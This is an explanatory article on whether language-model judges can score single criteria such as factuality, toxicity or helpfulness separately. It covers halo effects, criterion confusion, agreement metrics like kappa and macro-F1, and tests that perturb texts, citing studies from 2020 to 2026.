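# Judging one quality at a time: whether language-model judges can score helpfulness, factuality or toxicity separately

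## What it means to judge one criterion

A language-model judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Developers use judges because most open-ended requests have no answer key, and paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name and an early systematic test. It compared the judgments of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with some 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 votes from the public. GPT-4 agreed with humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. GPT-4 was a general-purpose judge, an ordinary chat model that judges through its prompt alone. Other developers create a fine-tuned judge by training a model further on evaluation data.

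Those votes recorded which answer people preferred overall. Many users now want a verdict on a single quality, or criterion, such as factuality, toxicity or helpfulness. A judge that often agrees with people on overall preference may still not score factuality when asked to. It may instead score its general impression of the answer and label that score factuality.

### From prompt to verdict

A judge's prompt normally contains the user's question, the answer to grade, the criterion, and the scale or list of permitted verdicts. Some prompts also contain a correct reference answer, and many include a request for a short explanation along with the verdict.

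In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. With one candidate this is pointwise grading, and R is a score or a yes/no verdict. With two it is pairwise comparison, and R is the better answer or a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models, while pointwise scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the developer changes the judge. Pairwise verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

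The criterion matters most here, but widely copied prompts often combine several criteria into one score. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then calls for a single rating from 1 to 10. Three years later, the pointwise template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses one number for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. A reader can't tell from a 6 on such a scale how accurate the answer was. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a prompt that does collect separate scores, from 1 to 5, for accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, though all in the same request.

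A prompt that covers only one criterion can be very short. *Aspect Critique*, a documentation page for the evaluation software Ragas, has two examples. In one, the judge answers only "yes" or "no" to whether the response is factually accurate. In the other, it answers only "safe" or "unsafe" to whether the response could cause harm. Both prompts omit the user's question. The judge can still check a complete statement such as "Paris is the capital of France", but it can't tell whether "Yes, all of them" is true without the question. Helpfulness is also hard to judge without knowing what the user wanted.

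### Two answers, three criteria

Suppose a user in Europe asks why winter is colder than summer. One model politely thanks the user, explains in three clear steps that the Earth's orbit carries it farther from the Sun in winter, and offers to draw a diagram. The explanation is false, since the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. A second model answers correctly but rudely: "Because your half of the planet tilts away from the Sun, you idiot, so the light comes in low and the days are short."

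A judge that isolates criteria would return these verdicts:

| Criterion | Polite but false | Correct but insulting |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | inaccurate | accurate |
| Toxicity | not toxic | toxic |
| Helpfulness, if a helpful answer must be correct | unhelpful | helpful |
| Helpfulness, if it means a clear and considerate reply | helpful | unhelpful |

When a judge compares an accurate but insulting answer with a polite but inaccurate one, it should prefer the insulting answer on factuality and the polite answer on toxicity. If it prefers the polite answer on both, something other than accuracy has determined its factuality verdict.

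Helpfulness needs two rows because people use the word in both senses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints the judge prompt of Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark for chat models. The prompt defines a helpful answer as one that responds correctly or follows the instructions. Under that definition, a false answer to a factual question should lose marks on both factuality and helpfulness. Isolating a criterion therefore means that its score depends only on what its definition includes, though the score may still be related to scores on other criteria.

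### What separate scores are for

If both answers about winter received 5 out of 10, their developers would learn almost nothing about what to fix, which is knowledge in one model and politeness in the other. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of twelve judges on student essays, Sunkavalli (2026) raises the same concern about teaching. When one general impression affects every sub-score, the student gets a distorted profile of strengths and weaknesses.

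Safety rules require a stricter separation of qualities. An operator who wants to block abusive replies needs a threshold on toxicity alone. Otherwise, an insulting reply could pass the filter because it explains winter correctly. The filter should also let through a polite reply that explains winter incorrectly, and a separate check has to catch the error.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that developers now use judges' verdicts on the individual items of a rubric, a written list of criteria, as rewards in training as well as in benchmarks. If politeness raises the factuality reward, training will push the model towards polite falsehoods even as its recorded factuality scores rise. This seems the most serious of the three cases, because the error affects the next model as well as the report on the last one.

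### Three ways of failing

Say that a judge passes the polite answer on factuality. The verdict is wrong, but it could be wrong for quite different reasons.

The judge may fail to detect the quality at all. It may have learned the same mistake about the Earth's distance, or it may be able to produce the right answer but fail to use it when judging. Zheng and colleagues give an example of the second problem. GPT-4 gave the right total, $280, when asked to add up the price of some books. When it judged two wrong answers to the same problem, it accepted a total of $295, and its explanation gave that figure as the sum of 100, 90 and 90. Over ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 with the default prompt and 3 times out of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but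 the type of error is clear enough.

A judge scoring factuality may detect a false claim but still give the answer a higher score for its courteous tone and numbered steps. This is called criterion confusion, where a verdict on one criterion changes because of a quality that belongs to another. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, damaged texts in controlled ways and found judges that barely reacted to some defects in the quality they were scoring, yet marked texts down for unrelated defects.

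The remaining possibility is that the judge applies a different definition from the user's. Some evaluators of summaries define factuality as agreement with the source document, even if the document is wrong. Similarly, a user may count any insult as toxic, while the judge counts only attacks on groups of people. That judge would rate "you idiot" as non-toxic, which is correct under its own definition.

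The right fix for a judge that disagrees with humans depends on why it disagrees. A reference answer helps a judge that cannot detect an error, but does little for one that detects the error and is swayed by a polite tone. If the judge and the humans define the criterion differently, the prompt needs better wording. To find the cause, an investigator can ask the judge the user's question directly, rewrite the answer in a different tone while keeping its claims, or spell out the definition and see whether the verdict changes. Agreement figures alone will not reveal the cause. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) computed several standard agreement metrics for the same judges and found that they showed similar patterns and gave little insight into why the judges and humans disagreed.

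### Human raters blur criteria too

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied the ratings that army officers gave their men on supposedly separate qualities. For one group of three raters, ratings of physique correlated on average .31 with those of intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". He concluded that a rater forms a general view of a man as good or inferior and lets it influence the rating of each quality, an error he named halo.

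Correlation does not prove halo, because strong writers often have both good grammar and good arguments, and an honest rater will give them high marks for both. Sunkavalli defines halo as the correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what true ability explains. Halo is a pattern across many answers, whereas criterion confusion concerns what influences a particular verdict. Model judges' scores are also strongly correlated, but it is harder to establish how much of that is halo. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Thorndike's work among their reasons for asking a judge about one criterion at a time.

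Raters can also confuse criteria when the people who design evaluations define them vaguely. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 practitioners of text generation and surveyed 61. They found that practitioners tend to conflate criteria that lack a clear or shared meaning. One interviewee said that linguists clearly distinguish fluency from grammaticality, but that most people in the field do not know the difference. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a 2020 review by Howcroft and colleagues, who found 204 names for qualities of text in 165 papers and reduced them to 71 distinct criteria. The survey adds that vague criteria can lower agreement between human evaluators.

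Hu and colleagues distinguish two faults in definitions of criteria. A definition may be clear but differ from the one other people use, or it may be too vague for annotators to be sure what it means. They asked 40 annotators which criteria a given defect should affect. With more detailed definitions, the annotators agreed more with one another and more often gave the answers the researchers expected, up to 94.4% of the time.

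Most tests of language-model judges treat human labels as correct. If annotators let tone influence their factuality labels, a judge that ignores tone will score lower.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. For pairwise comparisons, many papers call this exact match. Accuracy works poorly when one label is rare, as "toxic" usually is.

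Suppose people have labelled 50 of 1,000 answers toxic. One judge calls every answer harmless. Another flags 100 answers, 40 of them correctly, so it misses 10 toxic answers and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones.

| | Lazy judge | Working judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Toxic answers found | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 |

On accuracy the lazy judge wins, though it is useless.

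Macro-F1 corrects this by giving the rare label as much weight as the common one. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the judge's uses of a label that were right, and recall is the share of true cases it found. On the toxic label, the working judge has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.53. Its F1 on the harmless label is 0.96. The lazy judge scores 0.97 on the harmless label and 0 on the toxic one.

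Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is observed agreement and pₑ is chance agreement. The working judge flags 10% of answers and the humans 5%, so by chance both would say "toxic" on 0.5% of answers and "harmless" on 85.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.86, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50. If half the answers were toxic, a judge with the same error rates would get a kappa of about 0.74, so kappas from datasets with different shares of toxic answers are not directly comparable.

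Such gaps between raw agreement and kappa occur in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and points to the effect of a dominant rating category. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons with human votes, and found exact match 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51. Chance correction probably explains only part of this gap, because with two evenly used labels it would reduce 0.85 to about 0.70. The rest may well come from comparisons that humans called a tie, which the exact-match figure leaves out.

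For graded scores, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's r is 1 when the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the human scores and 0 when there is no linear relation; Spearman's version uses the ranks of the scores instead. A constant offset changes neither, so a judge that marks every answer exactly two points below the human score still has an r of 1. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, also reports the average size of the error and computes kappa on the pass/fail decision. The offsets can be large. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all correlated with human scores on a set of Brazilian essays at between .47 and .56, yet the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

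How closely a judge should agree with people depends on how well people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which concerns the accuracy of answers, the average human kappa was 0.80, and a judge at that level is doing about as well as the labels allow. Agreement also has to be measured on the criterion in question. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took the majority vote of three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus was 0.74 overall, but it ranged from 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the user to help to 0.34 on whether it embellished.

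## When scores on different criteria rise and fall together

Researchers can test whether a judge scores criteria separately without having correct labels. They have the judge score a few hundred answers on several criteria, then correlate the scores for each pair of criteria. If answers that score high on accuracy nearly always score high on tone too, the scores may all reflect one general impression of the answer. Most studies that look for such correlations find them, but it is harder to say how much they prove about the judge.

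### GPT-3.5 on news summaries

SummEval is a collection of machine-written news summaries that human experts scored for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source article. In 2024 Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the summaries on the same four criteria. The model analysed each summary before rating it, and the researchers averaged its scores over 20 runs. These scores correlated moderately with the experts', from .41 on fluency to .58 on coherence.

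For most pairs of criteria, GPT-3.5's scores correlated with each other much more strongly than the experts' scores did. Its scores for one criterion also sometimes followed the experts' scores for a different criterion more closely. For example, its fluency scores correlated better with the experts' relevance scores than with their fluency scores. This second pattern is more worrying because it suggests that GPT-3.5's fluency scores are a poor measure of fluency. But it could also occur if nearly all the summaries were fluent, because the experts' fluency scores would then hardly vary and no judge's scores could correlate well with them.

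Hu and colleagues also read some of the judge's explanations and found that those for fluency ratings sometimes included remarks about other criteria. This is direct evidence of criterion confusion in those cases, although they don't report how often it happened. Judges that agreed better with the experts did not separate the criteria better. GPT-4 had a higher average correlation with the experts than GPT-3.5 (.63 against .52), yet it seemed to confuse the criteria even more. Prometheus, a fine-tuned judge, had the lowest agreement (.34) and also showed serious confusion.

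Part of the gap between judge and experts may be purely statistical, because random error weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability here is the share of variation in a score that would recur if the same rater scored again. If fluency and coherence truly correlate at .7 in a set of summaries, experts with a reliability of .5 on both criteria would show a correlation of .35, while a judge with a reliability of .9 on both would show .63, even with no halo effect. Averaging 20 runs removes most of a judge's random error, so GPT-3.5's correlations should be somewhat higher than the experts' even if it judged the criteria separately. But the formula can't explain the stray remarks in the explanations, and it doesn't apply to the tests with deliberately damaged texts that Hu and colleagues ran next.

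### Five criteria and an overall verdict

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions from users of a public chatbot site. Four judges compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria, with the example that completeness is irrelevant to correctness. After giving these five verdicts, each judge had to consider how much each criterion mattered for the task and then give an overall verdict. The researchers converted all six verdicts to a scale from 1 to 5.

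They then measured how well the criterion scores predict the overall verdict, which they call schematic adherence. The basic equation is

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error

where the βs are weights estimated from the data. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, so that criteria can interact. The result is the higher R² of the two, where R² is the share of variation in the overall verdict that the equation accounts for.

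| Judge | Overall verdict explained by its own criterion scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not apply the rubric they were given. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) goes further by treating the unexplained share as the judge's implicit bias.

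Treating the unexplained part of the overall verdicts as bias seems too strong. The prompt asks the judge to choose weights for each task, while the equation uses one set of weights for every question. If a judge counted mainly correctness on programming questions and mainly style on poems, it would be following the prompt, but the equation would leave much of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. Random variation between verdicts and formatting failures also add to the unexplained part. When the researchers' program could not find a verdict in the judge's reply, it recorded "no preference", which happened for between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion verdicts, depending on the setting. These problems are unlikely to fully account for a judge whose criterion scores explain only a tenth of its overall verdicts, but they make the figures a poor measure of bias.

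They are also a poor measure of halo. If a single impression determined all five criterion scores and the overall verdict, the criterion scores would predict the verdict almost perfectly. GPT-4o-mini's 74% could therefore come from either careful weighing of separate criteria or a strong halo.

Feuer and colleagues also found that in one setting, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded .93 when averaged over the four judges, which is evidence for halo. They call this pattern factor collapse, meaning that the five scores behave almost like one.

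It is odd that the correlations are so high when the figures for schematic adherence are so low. A general impression strong enough to make the criteria correlate at .93 should also affect the overall verdict. Both results could hold if the correlations compare the average scores of whole models, because averaging over 500 questions cancels most of the noise in single verdicts. The paper does not make clear whether they do. If they do, they are weak evidence that the judge confuses the criteria, since the models in that setting ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125m, a very small model from 2022. A model that weak will lose to GPT-4 on correctness, completeness and style, so even a judge that scored each criterion accurately would produce highly correlated scores.

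The definitions in the prompt overlap too. Correctness includes avoiding typos and following instructions about style and formatting, and short answers typically score higher under the definitions of both correctness and conciseness. Even a judge that applied these definitions exactly would produce correlated scores.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same benchmark by Feuer and a partly different team, found a less complete collapse. It applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many scores by a few underlying variables, called factors. A criterion's loading shows how closely its scores follow a factor. Correctness, completeness and style loaded on the same factor at .81, .84 and .81. Conciseness (−.10) and safety (.10) hardly loaded on it, and conciseness mostly followed its own factor. GPT-4o thus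 gave much the same verdict on correctness, completeness and style but judged conciseness separately.

More recent judges show a similar pattern. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had 14 judges score answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They counted the independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in each judge's scores. The count ranges from one, when the four scores are nearly interchangeable, to four, when every criterion adds information of its own. The human scores needed four directions, while those of 11 of the 14 judges needed three or fewer.

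Random error raises this count, so some of the difference may again come from noisier human scores. The count also barely predicted how well a judge agreed with people (the correlation was .12). A judge can give four distinct scores and still draw distinctions where people do not.

### Answers that are good in several ways

The main objection to all this evidence, which also applies to human raters, is that good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. The more the answers vary in quality, the more of the raw correlation comes from the answers rather than the judge.

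Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, makes a closely related criticism of the reliability statistics that judge researchers have borrowed from educational testing. One of them is KR-20, which is high when the answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others too. In its standardised form, for K items with an average correlation of ρ between them,

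KR-20 = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

so it is really the average correlation between verdicts, adjusted for the length of the checklist.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them and returned usable output for 180. It got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting a claim that the answer did not contain. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones, so it reflected the answers rather than the judge's reliability. In simulations, Zhu held the error rate at 4.7% and changed only how widely the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

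Zhu acknowledges that the near-tie is partly luck. The judge's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, and if they had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47. The study also covers only one judge and the 13 questions left after the unusable output. But the argument does not depend on the tie, because data from one judge and one prompt cannot separate the judge's contribution from that of the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that the reliability of a judge-scored benchmark belongs to the benchmark and the judges together. When it compared only ten current frontier models, differences between the models fell to 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four question sets.

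Zhu criticizes *When Judgment Becomes Noise* only mildly. Feuer and colleagues computed Cronbach's alpha, the general form of KR-20, for each criterion, and most values were 0.9 or higher. They compared judges on the same benchmark, so differences between benchmarks could not distort the comparison. However, a judge with a higher alpha is not necessarily more accurate, because errors that a judge repeats across items can raise alpha. Zhu is more critical of *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the ability to judge.

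Zhu's remedy is to compute the same statistic on error-free labels and report both values. The same can be done for correlations between criteria. If trusted labels for factuality and clarity correlate at .6 on some set of answers and the judge's scores correlate at .8, only the extra .2 needs explaining. Feuer and colleagues had no human scores on their five criteria for this comparison. Hu and colleagues did, but random error in the experts' scores probably made the excess look larger than it was.

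### Subtracting the quality of the essay

Examiners in schools have the same problem with human raters, and educational measurement has a method for it. The method estimates how good each essay is, works out what scores a rater should then have given, and looks for correlation in whatever is left over. This leftover correlation is called residual halo. Sunkavalli used it in the audit of essay judges, with this model:

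log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the log odds that an essay receives score category k rather than the one below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge and δ the difficulty of the criterion. The term ρ accounts for differences between repeated runs, and τₖ for how hard it is to reach category k. Each essay has the same θ for all raters.

The fitted model gives an expected score for each combination of essay, judge and criterion. The standardized residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the standard deviation that the model predicts. For each judge, Sunkavalli correlated these residuals across all essays for each of the ten pairs of criteria, then averaged the ten correlations.

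In a toy example that shows the effect with simple subtraction, two judges score four essays for grammar and argument, and each essay has the same expected score on both criteria.

| Essay | Expected score | Judge A: grammar, argument | Judge B: grammar, argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4, 6 | 4, 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 8, 6 | 8, 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |

Judge A's grammar and argument scores correlate at .71, but this correlation comes entirely from the essays rather than halo. Its residuals are +1, −1, +1, −1 for grammar and +1, +1, −1, −1 for argument, and these are uncorrelated. Judge B's residuals are identical on the two criteria, so its residual halo is 1. Whenever judge B is too generous or too harsh about grammar, it is equally so about argument.

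In the real data, raw correlations between the judges' sub-scores on the Brazilian essays ranged from .48 to .79. After the subtraction, the residual halo ranged from .15 to .49.

The method can mistake accurate scoring for halo. It allows each essay a single level of quality, so if grammar and vocabulary are both better than the argument, even a perfect judge will have positive residuals on both language criteria, and these will count as halo. Residuals also move together when a judge's view of a whole essay differs from that of the other raters, and they don't show whether the judge let an impression spread or noticed a merit that the others missed. *Beyond reliability*, a study of people rating simulated performances, notes that for human raters, too, there is no standard way to calculate halo, and uses the spread of a rater's scores within each performance.

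### Judges against trained raters

Sunkavalli's audit covered 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, a national school-leaving exam with five official competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a 2012 competition dataset with two trained human raters per essay. The judges gave all sub-scores in one reply and returned only numbers. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data, though no outside body confirmed the date.

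On the Brazilian essays, the twelve judges had an average residual halo of .26. All six Claude models were between .15 and .22, while Llama 3.3, Qwen3-32B and two of Amazon's three Nova models were at .38 or above. Agreement with humans did not reveal these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite correlated with the human totals at .51 and .50, but their residual halo was .15 and .49. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent human raters also agreed significantly with one another and still showed halo.

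For the human baseline, Sunkavalli used sets 7 and 8 of the ASAP essays, which have separate scores for different traits. The trained raters had almost no residual halo on set 7 (.00 to .07) and .26 on set 8, for a pooled figure of .148. The pre-registered hypothesis required the judges' halo to exceed the human figure by more than .10, and it narrowly did, by .116. This suggested that judges show at least as much halo as trained raters. But the comparison was between Portuguese competencies and English traits, and the human baseline averaged two very different results.

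Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same traits on the same English essays as the human raters. Eleven judges took part, since the provider had withdrawn the twelfth during the study. This time a single model for each set covered judges and humans together, and the result reversed:

| Essays | Judges' residual halo, median (range) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .19 (.07–.36) | .36 and .47 |
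| Set 8 | .37 (.27–.58) | .53 and .59 |

On each set, no judge had more halo than the worse of the two human raters. On set 8, nine of the eleven judges had less halo than both humans, and the other two, Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B, fell between them.

The second comparison probably favours the judges, so it does not show that they have less halo than people. The human raters' figures rose from .00–.26 when the model covered only human scores to .36–.59 when it included the judges, although the human scores were the same. This is likely because all the raters share one θ, the estimated quality of an essay, which mostly reflects the judges' scores when the model includes eleven judges and two people. Where the two people scored an essay higher or lower overall than the judges did, their residuals moved together and counted as halo.

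Human and language-model ratings of overall quality can differ that much. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applied the same type of rating model to summaries and found a correlation of only .37 between quality estimated from human ratings and quality estimated from language-model ratings.

Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved until someone runs a pre-registered comparison on the same essays and traits, and concedes that a clean failure of the first test might not have prompted the second. The question does seem unresolved, since the audit gives no good reason to think that judges are either better or worse than trained raters in this respect. It does show that the judges' halo does not come entirely from the essays, because scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved it on the same texts.

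## Tests that change one quality or set two against each other

Correlations between scores may come from the judge or from the answers, and researchers can tell which by controlling the answers. One method is to damage a single quality of a good text and see which scores fall. If adding a contradiction leaves a text fluent but lowers its fluency score, the usual link between good writing and accurate content cannot explain the drop. Another method uses pairs of answers where people prefer the first on one criterion and the second on another. A judge that relies on a general impression will get at least one of these comparisons wrong.

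*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language-model judges, describes criterion confusion as a problem of discriminant validity. A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't track things it isn't supposed to measure. Changing one quality or setting two against each other tests this more directly than correlations do.

### Damaging one quality of a text

For their main experiment, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 short texts, made up of 400 summaries, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data from tables. GPT-4 wrote or improved most of them because many reference texts in the original datasets were poor. The researchers then made 18 damaged versions of each text. They used simple rules for four kinds of damage, including spelling mistakes and swapped sentences. For the other 14, they gave GPT-4 instructions and ten handwritten examples of each kind, then inspected a sample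 of the results.

One of the texts summarises a conversation about buying a tablet. Josh doesn't know which brand to choose, and Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple. The version with spelling mistakes has "wantts" and "kno". The version with conflicting facts is in correct English but says Brian recommends Apple. That change should lower the score for non-contradiction (whether the text conflicts with its source) but not for fluency.

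The judge scored every version from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. For each kind of damage p and each criterion c, the researchers computed the average drop in score:

average drop = (1/N) × Σₖ [M(xₖ, c) − M(p(xₖ), c)]

Here N is the number of texts, xₖ is an original text, p(xₖ) is its damaged version, and M is the judge's score. The originals scored close to 5, so the largest possible drop was about 4.

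The directional test measures how far scores drop on the criteria that the damage should affect, and the invariance test measures the drop on unrelated criteria. The first drop should be clearly above zero and the second should be zero. Some criteria include others, so bad grammar should lower the fluency score as well as the grammar score. Four of the 40 annotators checked each text in a sample to confirm which criteria the damage should affect.

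These are some of the average drops for GPT-3.5:

| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Wrong verb forms | 2.43 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Swapped sentences | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Deleted sentence | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |

GPT-3.5 failed both tests on some kinds of damage. Conflicting facts lowered its non-contradiction scores by 3.68, as they should, but also lowered its fluency scores by 2.80. That is more than the fluency drop from wrong verb forms, which do make a text less fluent. Swapping sentences lowered coherence scores by only 0.15, and deleting a sentence lowered informativeness scores by only 0.11.

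The confusion varied with the type of error. Adding details that the source did not support lowered the non-hallucination score by 2.17 points and the fluency score by only 0.27. Contradictions and bad grammar affected unrelated scores the most. Spelling mistakes alone lowered the non-contradiction score by 1.22 points, which matters to anyone who wants a separate factuality score.

The size of each drop depends partly on how much of the text the researchers changed. The conflicting-facts version of the tablet summary changes nearly every statement. The "negation" version changes only one, and changes of that kind lowered non-contradiction by 0.61 and fluency by 0.25. The human check has limits too. Raters were supposed to consider repetition when scoring fluency, but the annotators largely ignored it, as did GPT-3.5. Still, neither problem can explain why a contradiction in correct English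 should lower a text's fluency score by more than half of the available points.

The researchers also tested Prometheus, the fine-tuned judge, and GPT-4, which they ran on only a fifth of the texts because of the cost. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the directional test and worse on the invariance test, so it detected more defects but also changed more scores that those defects should not have affected. Prometheus did worst on both tests. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models are oversensitive by default, because the problem remained even when the prompt left the criterion blank.

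### Later tests with planted changes

All three of those judges are now old. Several studies from 2026 also introduce known changes, but do not measure how one defect affects a full set of other scores.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They first trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, and it did better than chance. This is weak evidence, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others and a classifier can learn which. For stronger evidence, they had the small model Mistral-7B write pairs of answers, one that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

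The researchers then kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. These figures probably understate how well the judge performs. An answer that does not mention emergency care fails both "advises emergency care" and "advises against emergency care", so the correct verdict stays the same. Mistral-7B may also have written some faulty pairs, although the researchers checked them for quality. The 37.7% figure is harder to dismiss, but it describes one small judge from 2024.

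*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) planted errors of known types in radiology reports and asked eight judges to name the type. The judges identified errors of location, severity and negation more often than errors in the imaging method or terminology. They also reported too many discrepancies and had trouble telling clinically important errors from harmless variation. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4 was similarly good at detection but poor at discrimination.

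Developers can now run both kinds of test on their own judges with the software described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026). The software generates edits that should change a verdict, and changes to layout, wording and length that should not.

### Stable verdicts that miss changes of meaning

A judge can pass every invariance test by never changing its verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore argue that researchers should always report two probabilities together:

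S = P(the verdict stays the same, given a harmless edit)

R = P(the verdict changes, given an edit that changes the correct verdict)

A judge that approves everything has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both are useless, but their scores average 0.5, the same as those of a mediocre judge with S = R = 0.5, so a single combined score can fail to distinguish a useless judge from a mediocre one.

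The study tested a single criterion, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. An example is the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" broadens the claim, and changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" strengthens it. Either edit can make a justified claim unjustified while leaving most of the words alone. The harmless edits changed the formatting, the level of formality or the order of the clauses.

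Three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which agreement was below 0.75. This left 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the meaning, but only 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless.

Many of the "harmless" edits failed because it is hard to reword a sentence without changing what it claims. The model that generated the edits had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which sound empty but add a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Even after the researchers filtered out such phrases, the annotators disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. The edits used to damage texts in the 2024 experiment could also have changed more than intended.

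Seven judges graded the sentences, which came from four domains. The researchers set the cutoffs for turning grades into verdicts so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. At those cutoffs, the judges were very stable (average S of 0.945) but missed about two thirds of the edits that changed the meaning (average R of 0.319).

| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
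| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |
| Extension to another domain | 44.5% |
| Removal of a stated condition | 37.9% |
| Added intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removal of a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Reordered clauses (harmless) | 8.4% |
| Change of formality (harmless) | 5.3% |
| Change of format (harmless) | 2.9% |

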